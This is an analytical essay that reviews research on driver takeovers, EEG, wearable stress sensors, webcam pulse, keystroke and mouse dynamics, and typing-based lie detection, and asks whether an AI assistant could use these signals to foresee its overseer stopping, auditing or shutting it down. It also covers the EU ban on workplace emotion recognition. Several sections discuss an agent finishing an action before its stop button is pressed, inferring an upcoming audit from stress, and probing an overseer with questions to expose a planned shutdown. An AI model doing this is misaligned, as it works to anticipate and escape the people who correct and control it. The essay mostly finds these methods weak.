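The largest recent study of real takeovers used no data on the driver's body. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, with video of the road and recordings of the car's motion. They excluded takeovers that led to a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light or sign, which made up 60% of the recordings. Their results therefore apply to drivers who reacted to something while following the road, and leave out most of the takeovers a driver would have planned.

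For the prediction task, Wang and Zhou chose situations in which the car was catching up with the vehicle ahead. The main input was *looming*, the closing speed divided by the remaining distance. A car 50 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a looming of 0.1 per second. They also simulated how a typical human driver would have braked over the previous second and calculated how far the actual looming exceeded the simulated value. For every additional 0.01 per second of excess, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%.

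The model had an AUC of 0.765 on drivers it had not seen in training, compared with 0.756 without the excess-looming term. It was also tested as an alarm at three settings.

| False-alarm rate | Takeovers detected | Detected at least 1 s early | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 33% | 20% | 1.00 s |
| 5.3% | 48% | 29% | 1.25 s |
| 11.6% | 58% | 38% | 1.25 s |

At the middle setting, an alarm multiplied the odds of a takeover by about nine, compared with nearly six for a flag from the fine-tuned Gemma model on web tasks. In the study's sample, 148 of the 215 alarms (69%) were right. That sample had only about four uneventful approaches for each takeover, and ordinary driving would presumably have many more. Wang and Zhou note that they cannot tell from their data how many false alarms a driver would get per hour. The warnings could not have come much earlier, because the researchers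 followed each approach for at most three seconds.

### What the driver's behaviour adds

In *From Prediction to Design*, Zhao and Gershon (2026) studied 1,565 transfers of control that 16 experienced drivers had started on real roads. A model that used only information about the surroundings was 78% accurate. Adding the car's motion raised this to 86%, and adding the driver's glances, hand position and side tasks raised it to 92%. The driver's behaviour gave the strongest cues of all the inputs.

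Those percentages measure how well the model could tell whether the driver was about to hand control to the automation or take it back. Every example ended in a transfer, so the percentages don't show how often the model would raise an alarm when nothing was about to happen. In a real car, the direction of a transfer is already known, because when the automation is on, the driver can only take control back. Some of the value of the hand-position data may come from people having their hands on the wheel when they drive manually.

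Drivers' behaviour is still informative. Before taking control back, they had their hands on the wheel more and spent less time on side tasks, while the traffic around them was denser and the car was slowing down. Before handing control to the car, they glanced more at the instrument cluster, the display behind the steering wheel. Zhao and Gershon found that taking back control, the driver's form of intervention, was consistently harder to predict than handing it over. Niels Wu (2026), in *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research*, a newsletter from the MIT laboratory where they work, reports that the changes were detectable "several seconds ahead" of the transfer.

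Predicting a takeover from such a pattern requires knowing how often the pattern appears without one. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) modelled where drivers looked around the time of 290 non-emergency disengagements. The model reproduced the observed pattern across drivers, but it generates the glances that accompany a known takeover, whereas a forecast has to infer a coming takeover from the glances. Drivers check their mirrors and instruments all the time, and most of these glances are not followed by a takeover.

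### Brain signals before braking and turning

Brain signals should in principle give an earlier warning than the eyes or hands, since the brain prepares a movement before the muscles carry it out. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *EEG potentials predict upcoming emergency brakings during simulated driving*, used EEG and muscle activity to detect upcoming hard braking before the driver visibly responded.

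In The Engineer's *Drivers' brain signals could help reduce braking distances*, Haufe explained that adding EEG to the other sensors let the system detect an emergency only 130 milliseconds earlier on average. At 100 km/h, this shortens the braking distance by 3.66 metres, which could prevent a crash. Haufe, Kim and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with a real car in *Electrophysiology-based detection of emergency braking intention in real-world driving* and got similar results, so the effect does not depend on the simulator.

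In these cases, traffic forced the drivers to brake. The electrodes picked up an intention that had existed for only a fraction of a second, which is better described as the start of a reaction than as a plan.

A newer study, *Mind2Drive* (Alosaimi, Alhamdan and colleagues, 2026), reports a longer warning for unforced manoeuvres. The researchers recorded EEG from four people driving a small electric car on public roads in Durham, England. The car had no automation to take over from, so the models predicted whether the driver would be going straight, turning left or turning right up to one second later. The best of the 12 models averaged 90.7% accuracy. Performance peaked for predictions 400 to 600 milliseconds ahead and was only slightly worse at one second.

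This may not be a second of advance notice, because Alosaimi and colleagues labelled each stretch of EEG with what the car was doing a fixed time later. A turn usually lasts longer than a second, so the car would often already have been turning when the prediction was made. Recognising a turn in progress is easier than predicting its start, and would also explain why accuracy hardly fell as the interval grew. A fairer test would count only the moments just before a turn begins.

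The drivers also covered the same nine-kilometre route eight times each, after two practice runs. The training and test data came from the same drives, so the models were never tested on a new driver or a new road. The models did better on nearly raw recordings than on recordings cleaned of interference. Alosaimi and colleagues treat this as a practical finding about how to prepare the data. It may also mean that some of the useful signal came from eye movements and tense muscles, which EEG electrodes pick up along with brain activity, in which case a camera might do as well as the electrodes.

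### How far ahead the signals reach

In driving, EEG adds about a tenth of a second of warning, looming gives a second or so, and changes in the driver's behaviour give several seconds. This would be too short to help a human passenger much, but a software agent could finish a command or send a message in less than a second. An agent with a camera pointed at its overseer might conceivably notice a hand moving towards the stop button in time to complete what it was doing. None of these studies tested that situation, and an overseer at a desk constantly reaches for the keyboard and mouse for reasons other than stopping the agent.

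Gaze and posture are informative in a car because the driver has to act on particular objects. The driver needs the wheel or the pedals to take over, and it helps to check the instrument cluster before handing over control. The driver's eyes and hands move to these objects shortly before the act, and a camera can record the movement. Someone who plans to audit an AI system next week does not need to look at or reach for anything today.

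The driving studies do not test whether gaze or pulse could reveal a plan to intervene on a later day. Pakdamanian and colleagues used the 10 seconds before a takeover request, Wang and Zhou's recordings begin 10 seconds before the automation switches off, and Alosaimi and colleagues tried to predict at most one second ahead. Such data could not reveal a sign that appears days before an intervention, if there is one. To look for one, researchers would have to compare recordings of people who had already decided to intervene later with recordings of people who had not, while both groups did the same work.

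## Stress readings from wearable sensors

A driver's hands move towards the wheel seconds before a takeover, but if an overseer is uneasy about next week's audit, worry might affect their pulse days before it begins. Many people already wear a watch that records their pulse all day.

### What stress does to the body

Stress activates the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for effort, and reduces activity in the parasympathetic system, which slows the body at rest. The heart beats faster. *Heart-rate variability*, the variation in the time between beats, usually falls, because much of it comes from parasympathetic nerves that slow the heart a little with every out-breath. Breathing tends to become quicker and shallower. Sweat glands in the palms and fingers become more active, which raises skin conductance, which polygraphs also record.

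Things other than stress can also cause these changes. Exercise raises the pulse, caffeine and pleasant excitement stimulate the sympathetic system, and talking alters breathing, which changes heart-rate variability. Rahim Esfandyarpour, an engineer quoted in IoT M2M Council's *Researchers develop wearable for measuring stress*, considers heart and skin readings unspecific for this reason, and says that diet, surroundings and time of day also distort them. In Northwestern University's *wearable polygraph detects hidden stress* (2026), the engineer John Rogers argues that even three or four kinds of measurement are too few to determine stress reliably. Both men build devices with more sensors, so they have an interest in pointing out the weaknesses of simpler ones, but more sensors do seem to help. Singh, Georgara and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Level Fusion for Robust Wearable Affect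 Recognition*, found that accuracy rose as they combined more signals.

Exercise is probably the easiest of these influences to allow for, because most wearables also contain a motion sensor. *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (2025) reports 89% accuracy in telling stress from a calm baseline, and 82% when physical exercise is added as a third category. Some drop is normal with three categories instead of two. Caffeine and excitement are harder to allow for, because motion sensors don't detect them.

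### The standard dataset

Much of the research uses one public set of recordings, which Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues (2018) presented in *Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection*. It covers 15 people, who each wore a chest strap and a wristband for one session of about two hours.

*Time Series Classification via Topological Data Analysis* (2021) describes the procedure. Participants first spent about 20 minutes on something neutral, such as reading a magazine. In the stress condition, which lasted about ten minutes, they gave a five-minute talk to an audience and then counted backwards from 2023 in steps of 17. In the amusement condition, they watched funny clips for about seven minutes. Some participants had the stress condition first and others the amusement condition, with meditation in between to calm them.

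Researchers usually label the data by condition, so every second of the talk counts as stress, whatever the speaker felt. *Deep-seeded Clustering for Emotion Recognition from Wearable Physiological Sensors* (2023) points out that the participants' own reports could serve as labels instead.

The three conditions differ in length, which affects how to interpret accuracy scores. *Stress Classification and Personalization* (2021) divided the recordings into 564 one-minute windows of baseline, 311 of stress and 165 of amusement. A model that always predicted "baseline" would be right 54% of the time on the three-way task, and one that always predicted "not stress" would be right 70% of the time on the two-way task of separating stress from everything else. Schmidt and colleagues reached up to 80% on the three-way task and 93% on the two-way task.

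### Strangers and people the model has seen

In *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, Oliver and Dakshit (2025) measured how much these scores depend on whether the model was trained on data from the same person. They trained a separate copy of a small transformer, a type of neural network, on each of eight signals from the chest strap. Each copy classified one-second windows as baseline, stress or amusement. One test was leave-one-subject-out. The other used the first 80% of each participant's windows for training and the last 20% for testing.

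| Signal | Strangers | Known people |
|---|---|---|
| Heart (ECG) | 83.0% | 99.94% |
| Skin conductance | 75.3% | 99.95% |
| Breathing | 69.0% | 99.95% |
| Muscle activity | 60.7% | 99.91% |
| Temperature | 55.0% | 99.93% |
| Chest motion (three axes) | 75.0–80.0% | 99.73–99.86% |
| Average of all eight | 72.1% | 99.89% |

Average accuracy on new people is 18 percentage points above always answering "baseline", but it varies a lot between signals. The temperature model learned essentially nothing that carried over to a new person. Its accuracy was 55%, and its sensitivity averaged 34% across the three categories, compared with 33% for always giving the same answer.

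The heart model's 83% accuracy greatly understates how well it detected stress. Its average sensitivity was 66%. A model that recognised every baseline and stress window but no amusement would have almost the same results, with about 84% accuracy and 67% average sensitivity. This implies that the heart model separated the stress test from quiet reading almost perfectly in people who were not in its training data, but almost never recognised amusement.

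However, it may have detected something other than stress. One axis of the motion sensor scored 80%, more than any of the bodily signals except the heart. People move and hold themselves differently when giving a talk than when reading a magazine, and Oliver and Dakshit conclude that the motion sensor captured movement and context more than stress. Talking could also have raised the heart signal's score, because it changes breathing, which affects the heartbeat. An overseer worrying silently at a desk would show neither the movement nor the effects of talking.

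The 99.9% for known people is even harder to interpret. One second of a recording looks much like the next, and each person had only one session, so the test windows came at most a few minutes after training windows from the same condition. Suppose someone's skin was at 33.2 °C while they read and at 33.9 °C during the talk. A model could label nearly every later window correctly by memorising those two temperatures, even though they might be reversed on another day. The temperature results look very much like this, since temperature was useless for strangers but almost perfect for known people. Oliver and Dakshit say that, with only one session per person, the 28-point gap can't be attributed to personalisation alone.

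Another of their experiments adds to the doubt. They tested the models trained on known people, without retraining, on a different signal from the one each had learned. A model trained on heart signals classified temperature readings with an F1 of 0.92, and results were similar for most other pairs of bodily signals. Over one second, a heart trace has sharp spikes while a temperature trace is almost flat, so it is hard to see what physiological pattern the two could share. The models may have picked up some feature of the session or the data processing. Models trained on motion scored only 0.21 to 0.26 on the bodily signals, about the same as always answering "baseline" (0.23).

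*From Stress to Affect* (Hagos, Aryal and Burge, 2026) reports a score of 99.0% on WESAD using combined wrist and chest signals. This was a leave-one-subject-out test, in which the model is tested on a person whose data was not used to train it. On a second dataset, in which 48 people watched film clips and rated their own feelings, the paper reports 90% to 92% accuracy in predicting whether a rating was high or low, again for people not included in the training data.

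If these results hold up, they largely solve the difficulty with strangers, at least in the laboratory, but there are reasons to wait for an independent replication. On the same WESAD data, two simpler models in the paper scored 60% and 68%, and the weaker one's accuracy ranged from 25% to 87% across participants. Each window contained only ten readings per signal, and the simpler models received their average, spread, minimum, maximum and overall change. The exact order of ten readings seems unlikely to be enough to raise accuracy from 68% to 99%. The paper also gives two accuracies, 91.1% and 98.2%, for what appears to be the same network on the same wristband signals. Hagos and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have used cues from the participants' activity.

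### A different activity or population

Changing what people are doing is a better test of whether a model has learned to recognise stress. For *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?*, Sahu, Gupta and Lone (2025) recorded heart signals and skin conductance from 111 students at an Indian institute. The students came in groups of three, and each gave a speech, joined a group discussion and was interviewed. After each activity, they rated their own anxiety on a five-item questionnaire.

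When training and test data came from the same activity, the best model had an AUC of 0.82. It flagged 72% of anxious cases and correctly left 74% of the others unflagged, so a flag multiplied the odds of anxiety by 2.7. Training on one activity and testing on another lowered the AUC to between 0.59 and 0.62. The students were the same in both tests, so training on a person's data helped little when that person was doing a different activity.

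Sahu and colleagues also exchanged data with two earlier studies, one of which was WESAD. The other included a speech, so they could test different populations on the same activity. Models trained on one group of speakers and tested on the other had an average best AUC of 0.62. They caught about 60% of anxious cases and wrongly flagged about 40% of the rest, so a flag multiplied the odds of anxiety by only 1.5.

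For an AI assistant, the change of activity is probably the bigger obstacle. It might have months of data on an overseer reviewing code and answering e-mail, but none on that overseer deciding to shut a system down.

### Stress outside the laboratory

Researchers know when the stressful part of a laboratory experiment begins, but in daily life somebody has to label the stressful periods, and a detector's accuracy depends on the quality of those labels. *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (2025) uses one dataset that falls between these two settings. Ten drivers in Tunisia sat in a parked car for half an hour and then drove through a city while an observer in the back seat rated their stress. The parked period counts as unstressed and the driving as stressed, so a model could do well by detecting that the car is moving.

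Field studies more often rely on people's own ratings, and their accuracy tends to be lower. Sahu and colleagues describe one by Coutts and colleagues, who recorded the heart signals of 652 people over four weeks and asked them once a week how anxious they had been. A neural network could tell high from low anxiety using heart-rate variability, with an accuracy of 63% on daytime data and 69% on night data. Daytime accuracy was probably lower because activities like climbing stairs and drinking coffee also affect heart signals. A workplace assistant would normally have only the daytime data.

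One rating per week is also a crude label, because it combines good and bad days and depends on what the person remembers and what they mean by "anxious". Part of the error in such studies therefore comes from the ratings, and a detector could be somewhat more accurate than its score indicates. This doesn't help anyone who wants to use the detector, because they have no better labels to train it on.

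Changes of place and time cause the same problem outside the laboratory as changes of activity do inside it. Sahu and colleagues cite a study of 678 people in eight countries in which models that inferred mood from phone sensors performed poorly, whether the training data came from the same country or a different one. In another study, models that detected depression in one year's group of students did worse on the next year's group at the same institution. They did better when some of the same people were in both groups, which is evidence that data from a person is still somewhat useful the next year.

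### The ring with 92% accuracy

In November 2026, a new smart ring developed by Yasser Khan, Md Farhad Hassan and colleagues at the University of Southern California seemed to have overcome many of these problems. *The ultimate mood ring senses your stress before you* (McRae, 2026) reported that the ring was 92% accurate. The team published its results in *Science Advances*.

*Detecting Human Stress with Light* (Optics & Photonics News, 2026) describes a ring that measures sweat by shining two near-infrared beams into the finger. Water absorbs one beam, so its reflection changes when the sweat glands become active. The other serves as a reference. The same optics also record the pulse. Using light avoids the main weakness of electrodes, which lose contact with the skin or dry out over a day of wear.

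Six people wore a stress-sensing smart ring in short tests, and two wore it for 12 hours. *В США создали умное кольцо, которое определяет уровень стресса с помощью света*, a Russian-language news report by Вильтовский, gives the detailed results.

| Test | Ring | Gel electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| Stress or relaxation, short tests | 92.3% | 78.0% |
| With exercise and heat added | 100% | 74.6% |
| After 12 hours of wear (two people) | 79.6% | 57.4% |

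The ring's developers also compared its sweat signal with that of a commercial gel sensor on four people, and the two agreed 86% of the time on average. This shows that light can replace electrodes, but the comparison did not test whether the sweat came from stress.

Neither of these reports states whether the ring's neural network was tested on people left out of its training, which made a difference of 28 points on WESAD. Six people are also too few to show how well it would work for someone new. Even if a detector worked for all six, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people it works for would extend down to 54%. The ring also did better in the harder test, with exercise and heat, than in the easier one, which suggests that chance had a large effect on the scores. The 80% after 12 hours is closer to what a wearer could expect in daily use, although it comes from only two people.

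Khan and colleagues plan to follow 40 people in an office for a year, which would be much more informative about overseers at work. The network runs inside the ring, which is reassuring because the raw data need not leave it, and an assistant would learn the wearer's stress level only if someone gave it access to the result.

### Pulse from a webcam

An assistant that can see the overseer's face may not need a wearable. Each heartbeat sends slightly more blood through the skin, which changes the face's colour too little for people to notice but enough for a camera to record. Software averages the colour over an area such as the forehead and checks for a regular rhythm. *Digital twins in sports science* describes using this technique, called remote photoplethysmography, to measure an athlete's heart-rate variability without contact.

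Heart-rate variability is harder to measure with a webcam than the pulse itself. A typical webcam takes 30 frames per second, or one every 33 milliseconds, and the intervals between successive heartbeats often differ by about that much. Software can estimate what happened between frames, but only if the signal is clean. Head movements, changing light from the screen and video-call compression all disturb it. By comparison, the chest strap used for the 83% heart result on WESAD took 700 readings per second through electrodes. An ordinary webcam doesn't measure skin conductance, although thermal cameras can pick up related changes on the forehead and around the eyes.

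The assistant also needs continuous video. Counting 70 heartbeats per minute requires more than two frames per second, so a system that receives one frame per second or an occasional screenshot can't do it. An overseer can prevent this by switching off the camera.

Even a perfect webcam measurement would give the assistant no more information than a chest strap does now, and the results for new activities and populations show that a chest strap can provide very little.

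### What long acquaintance adds

An assistant that works with the same overseer every day has two advantages over a detector used on a stranger. It can learn what is normal for that person, and it can collect many readings.

Resting pulse and skin conductance differ so much between people that it helps to know what is normal for each person. Oliver and Dakshit scaled each known person's signals by that person's own average, but had to scale a stranger's signals by other people's averages. Some of the 28-point gap might therefore disappear if the sensor first recorded a new user sitting still for a few minutes. Better data may also help. *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration* (2026) found that marking the corrupted stretches of wrist recordings provides part of the benefit of adjusting to each user.

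Each flag from the weak detector in the first section, with rates of 54% and 46%, multiplies the odds of stress by 1.17. If the errors are independent, nine flags in a row multiply the odds by 4.2, slightly more than the factor of 4 from one flag by the detector with rates of 80% and 20%.

But nine readings from such a detector will rarely all agree. Even if the person is stressed throughout, the chance that all nine flag stress is about 1 in 256. Usually there are both flags and non-flags, which cancel out, so five flags and four non-flags give no more evidence than a single flag. For a majority vote to be right 80% of the time, the assistant would need about 110 independent readings. It would need about 17 if each reading were right 60% of the time, as with the anxiety models tested on a new population.

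A smartwatch can take 110 readings in two minutes, but they would not be independent. If a strong coffee has raised the overseer's pulse, it raises every reading that morning, and a loose strap or a bad night's sleep has the same kind of effect. Statisticians express this as an effective number of readings:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of readings and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If the correlation is 0.1, 110 readings are worth about nine independent ones, and a majority vote is right roughly 60% of the time, compared with 80% if the errors were independent. Adding more readings can never make the total worth more than ten independent ones. To do better, the assistant would have to spread its readings over many days, and the overseer would have to remain in the same state all that time.

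All of this evidence is about stress, and the assistant would still have to infer from stress that the overseer plans to intervene. Suppose an overseer is stressed on 30% of ordinary days and on 45% of days just before an audit. These invented figures assume that audits are fairly stressful. An assistant that was certain the overseer was stressed today could multiply the odds of an audit by 1.5. If audits fall on one working day in 200, the probability would rise from 0.5% to about 0.75%. Further stress readings that day would not raise it, because the assistant already knows the overseer is stressed.

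It could do better if this overseer reacted distinctively to upcoming audits, but with one audit every 200 working days, collecting ten examples of that reaction would take about eight years.

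## Keystrokes and mouse movements at work, and what EU law allows

An overseer who wears no smartwatch and keeps the webcam off still has to type and click. Software can record both without extra hardware, so an office assistant could collect these signals more easily than pulse data.

### What a keyboard and mouse record

Typing research relies mostly on timing. *Dwell time* is how long a key stays down, and *flight time* is the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next. Researchers also time sequences of two or three keys and count delete-key presses as a rough measure of corrections. For the mouse, software logs the pointer's position many times a second and uses it to calculate speed, acceleration, changes of direction and how far the path strays from a straight line to the target.

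Stress could plausibly alter all of these, because it tenses muscles and disrupts the attention needed to plan a movement. Banholzer, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress*, draw on a theory that stress adds random noise to the nerve signals that steer the muscles. A stressed person would then have to move more slowly or correct course more often.

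An ordinary chat message doesn't show how it was typed, because it reaches the assistant as finished text. The page or program where the overseer types has to record the keystroke timing and pass it on. A few lines of code in a web form can do this, but an overseer can get around it by writing the message in another program and pasting it in.

### Office tasks in the laboratory

The best-known public recordings of simulated office work come from the Dutch SWELL project. For *Detecting work stress in offices by combining unobtrusive sensors*, Koldijk, Neerincx and Kraaij had 25 people write reports and prepare presentations in three blocks. In the neutral block, participants took as long as they needed, up to 45 minutes. In another, they had two thirds of that time, and in the third, eight e-mails interrupted them. A webcam, a depth camera, body sensors and a logging program recorded them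 throughout. The best model distinguished neutral from stressful blocks with 90% accuracy.

Posture contributed most to that result, followed by facial expressions, so the result is not good evidence about keyboards and mice. It may not be good evidence about stress either. Participants took a break between blocks, and a slight change in how they sat afterwards could help identify the block regardless of how they felt. The e-mails also changed what people did at the computer. Koldijk and colleagues found that participants' ratings of mental effort were easier to predict than their ratings of stress.

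They also describe a typing experiment by Vizer and colleagues (2009). Participants wrote an e-mail after a demanding mental or physical task. The best model detected mental stress with 75% accuracy, and adjusting for each person's normal typing improved accuracy by 13.1% on average.

In 2023, Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues at ETH Zurich compared mouse and keyboard data with heart-rate variability as ways to detect stress. For *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection*, they simulated an office in which 90 participants planned appointments and recorded and analysed data. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss model detects stress from how we click and type*, stressed participants moved the pointer more often and less precisely, and made more typing mistakes. Mouse and keyboard data gave an F1 score of 0.625 for stress, better than heart-rate variability. That score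 is modest, since random guessing between two equally common classes gives 0.50. Beating heart-rate variability is also less impressive than it sounds, because cardiac measures work poorly outside the task on which researchers train them.

### A large experiment with the mouse

Most studies of stress and mouse movement have had a few dozen participants. Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking stress via the computer mouse?*, recruited 994 people online, who used their own mice. Participants first practised four tasks: clicking on circles, dragging circles into a box, moving a slider and following a moving circle. They then repeated the tasks under either high or low stress. The high-stress group believed they were taking a test of some aspect of intelligence, and had to count squares among hundreds of similar shapes before each mouse task. The low-stress group had an easier count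 and a neutral explanation.

The researchers made 59 comparisons of mouse features between the groups, and only one was still significant after they corrected for the number of tests in each task. They also trained 24 models to predict whether a person was in the stressful condition. The best reached 59% accuracy, and most were close to 50%. A neural network given pictures of the pointer's path did no better, although the pictures were detailed enough for it to tell clicking from dragging with 100% accuracy.

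One reason could be that the stressful condition was not very stressful. Participants in it rated their stress at 1.03 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.89 in the other group. With a gap that small, even a model given everyone's rating would have told the groups apart with an AUC of only about 0.54. But Freihaut and colleagues also tried to predict each person's own ratings of how pleasant and how agitated they felt, regardless of group, and no model did noticeably better than giving everyone the average rating. This is fairly strong evidence that a general-purpose model can't detect mild stress from a stranger's mouse movements, though severe stress might still be detectable.

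Their review of earlier work makes the positive results look less secure. In a laboratory experiment with 53 people, Freihaut and Göritz compared 24 measures of mouse use and found no systematic difference between high and low stress. Sun and colleagues tested 49 people and found a difference in measures of muscle stiffness, but their two conditions did not differ in physiological arousal. Many other pilot studies reported promising results but had no follow-up. Freihaut and colleagues consider this a possible sign that null results went unpublished. Researchers can also choose among dozens of features and several ways of cleaning the data, so some will find an association by chance.

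### Stress at people's own desks

Field studies of typing are about as old as the laboratory work. Epp, Lippold and Mandryk (2011) collected people's keystrokes and reports of their feelings, and built classifiers for 15 emotional states. The six best classifiers, for confidence, hesitance, nervousness, relaxation, sadness and tiredness, were 77% to 88% accurate, but these figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common each state was in the test. Epp and colleagues used one model for everyone, whereas Khan and colleagues, in another early study summarised by Koldijk and colleagues, looked for links between computer use and mood in each of 26 people separately. Computer use correlated significantly with how pleasant people felt in 31% of them, and with arousal in 27%. Any link was therefore absent or too weak to detect in most people.

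Banholzer and colleagues followed 70 employees of a European technology company for seven weeks. Twice a day, their software recorded mouse movements for half an hour and then asked employees how they felt. Employees reported stress, defined as feeling both unpleasant and agitated, in 10.1% of 1,829 responses. Stressed employees tended to move the mouse either quickly and imprecisely or slowly and precisely, so neither speed nor accuracy was related to stress by itself. When either pattern was clear, the odds of stress were about 1.5 times as high, which would raise its probability from 10% to around 15%.

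The researchers found that association in the data they analysed, but didn't test whether it could predict stress in new recordings. It was no longer statistically significant when they replaced the yes-or-no definition of stress with a graded score. Difficult work could also explain it, since a fiddly spreadsheet causes stress and requires careful mouse movements.

In the Finnish pilot study *Different Methods to Detect Stress in Knowledge Workers*, researchers logged the computer use of 38 people over five months to look for slower changes. Participants who were more exhausted or distressed at the start had lower values on some measures of mouse use in the following months, but their keyboard use did not change in the same way. This doesn't fit well with the idea that typing rhythm reveals more than mouse use.

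The most informative field study is the ETH team's follow-up, *One does not fit all* (Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues, 2025). The team recorded mouse, keyboard and heart data from 36 office employees for eight weeks and asked them about their stress during working hours. They then compared models trained on other people's data with models trained on the same person's data, and tested the personalised models on whole blocks of held-out data.

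The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and reported stress. Its last column converts this into the chance that a model would correctly identify the more stressful of two moments, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training data | Correlation | Two moments ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.078 | 53% |
| Other people, with changes over time | 0.096 | 53% |
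| Same person, mouse and keyboard | 0.188 | 56% |
| Same person, best choice of model and inputs | 0.296 | 60% |

Models trained on eight weeks of real office data could barely detect stress in people they hadn't been trained on. Personalised models did better, but the 0.296 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers reached it by optimising over several kinds of model and sets of inputs, and some combinations will look good by luck. The two ETH studies used different measures of performance, so we can't calculate exactly how much accuracy fell between the simulated office and real ones, but *One does not fit all* concludes that stress detection from field data "remains challenging".

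Personalised models also had to learn from weeks of the person's own stress ratings, which an assistant would not normally have. Without those ratings, an assistant could record an overseer's typing for a year without being able to tell which days had been stressful.

### False answers and unexpected questions

An overseer who wants to keep an audit secret might have to mislead the assistant, and experiments have detected lying much more accurately than stress. In *Covert lie detection using keyboard dynamics*, Monaro, Galante and colleagues (2018) asked people to type answers to 18 questions about their identity. Half answered truthfully, while the rest used a false identity they had memorised from a fake ID card. Models trained on 40 participants were right about 90% to 100% of the time when judging whether 20 new ones were lying.

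The result held up in a second experiment, in which the same team tested the original models on 151 people recruited online. Average accuracy was 89%. The models had no earlier data from these participants, who used their own computers and were much older on average than the students in the first experiment. Almost half of those who began the online test are missing from the analysis, mainly because they skipped questions or had unsuitable devices or browsers. Still, this is better evidence of generalisation than any of the stress studies offer.

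The questions were of three kinds. Control questions were about things the liars could not hide from the experimenter, such as hair colour, so the liars answered these truthfully. Expected questions were about details on the card, such as the month of birth. Unexpected questions were about facts that follow from those details but were not on the card, such as the person's zodiac sign. A liar who has memorised a date of birth has to work out the sign, which truth tellers already know.

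| Question | Wrong answers, truth tellers | Wrong answers, liars |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Expected | 0 of 160 | 3 of 160 |
| Unexpected | 3 of 120 | 81 of 120 |

When Monaro and colleagues removed these errors from the inputs, accuracy on the 20 new participants dropped to around 68%. The remaining inputs measured timing. A typical liar took 3.5 seconds to begin typing, compared with 1.6 seconds for a truth teller, and also typed more slowly and waited longer before pressing Enter. But the best clue was an error such as someone born on 2 December claiming to be a Capricorn, which an assistant could spot in the text without recording keystrokes. *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and mouse dynamics* (Monaro, Gamberini and Sartori, 2017) had used the same method with mouse clicks, and there too errors on the unexpected questions helped to identify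 the liars.

The control questions are the closest match to an overseer's usual situation. An overseer who knows about next week's audit and types "please fix the failing test" is telling the truth while keeping a secret. Similarly, the liars typed their real hair colour while keeping up a false identity. On those true answers, the models were right 47.5% of the time in training and 50% on new people, which is no better than chance. With 60 participants and four very short answers each, the experiment can't rule out a slight difference, but it found no evidence that liars type differently when what they type is true.

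An overseer also doesn't have to lie about an audit, since they can just not mention it. *False Identity Detection Using Complex Sentences* points out that unexpected questions can't always be used, for instance when a guilty person only has to deny having done something. An overseer who is never asked about an audit doesn't even have to deny it.

An assistant could, however, ask the overseer about upcoming work. If it offers to start a two-week data migration on Monday, an overseer who knows that a shutdown is due on Wednesday has to make up an answer. A long pause or an odd answer might then be a clue. But people also pause to check a calendar or answer the phone, and the assistant, unlike the experimenters, doesn't know the true answer. Monaro and colleagues note that a question no longer works once the person has prepared for it, and an overseer could easily prepare an answer such as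 "I'll let you know".

Most assistants would also have no confirmed lies to learn from. To test whether a model could work without them, Monaro and colleagues trained one only on the 20 original truth tellers and had it flag anyone who typed differently. In the new group, it flagged all ten liars but also three of the ten truth tellers. At those rates, if one answer in 200 were a lie, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct.

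### What the EU bans

In the European Union, using typing to infer an employee's emotions is mostly illegal, regardless of accuracy. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban. Pingen (2025) reports that national authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

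The law's reasons are partly scientific. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 44*, part of the Act's introductory text, cites "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". The ETH field results support the objections about reliability and generalisability. The Act's other reason is the imbalance of power between employers and employees, which would remain even if the detectors became accurate.

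The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban aren't binding, but they show how it expects authorities to apply the law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly, to include virtual workspaces and recruitment, and the exceptions narrowly. The safety exception covers systems that protect life or health, but not those that only protect property or prevent fraud, and the company may not use the data for anything else. Monitoring employees for stress or burnout does not count as medical use, which suggests that the Commission thinks the ban covers stress detection. Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions under the Act, so a system that detects a tired pilot is allowed.

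### Typing, text and intentions

The guidelines apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The law firm Freshfields lists keystroke patterns as an example. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the guidelines do not extend the ban to inferring emotions from written text. An office assistant may therefore infer that an overseer is angry from the words "this is useless, stop", but its provider may not have it infer this from how fast the overseer typed them.

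It is less clear whether the ban covers intentions, which matter more here than emotions. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes systems that infer "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, but the ban itself, in Article 5(1)(f), mentions only emotions. Earlier drafts of the definition also listed "thoughts" and "states of mind", which legislators dropped, according to Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*.

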